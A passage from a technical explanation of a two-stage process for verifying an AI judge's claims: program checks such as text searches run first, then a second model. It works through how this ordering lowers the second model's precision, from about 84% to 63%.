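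A failed early check can make later ones unnecessary. If a text search shows that the line quoted in B doesn't exist, a model doesn't need to check whether the quotation supports the complaint. The model check is still needed when the search finds the line, because a judge can attach a real quotation to a false claim.

Running the program checks first also leaves a smaller share of false claims for the second model, which lowers its precision. If 22 of 100 claims are false and the program checks remove 15 of them, the second model judges 85 claims, of which seven are false. With a recall of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, its precision would be about 63%, compared with 84% if it judged all 100. The remaining claims are probably also harder to judge, so a developer should test the second model on claims that have already passed the program checks.
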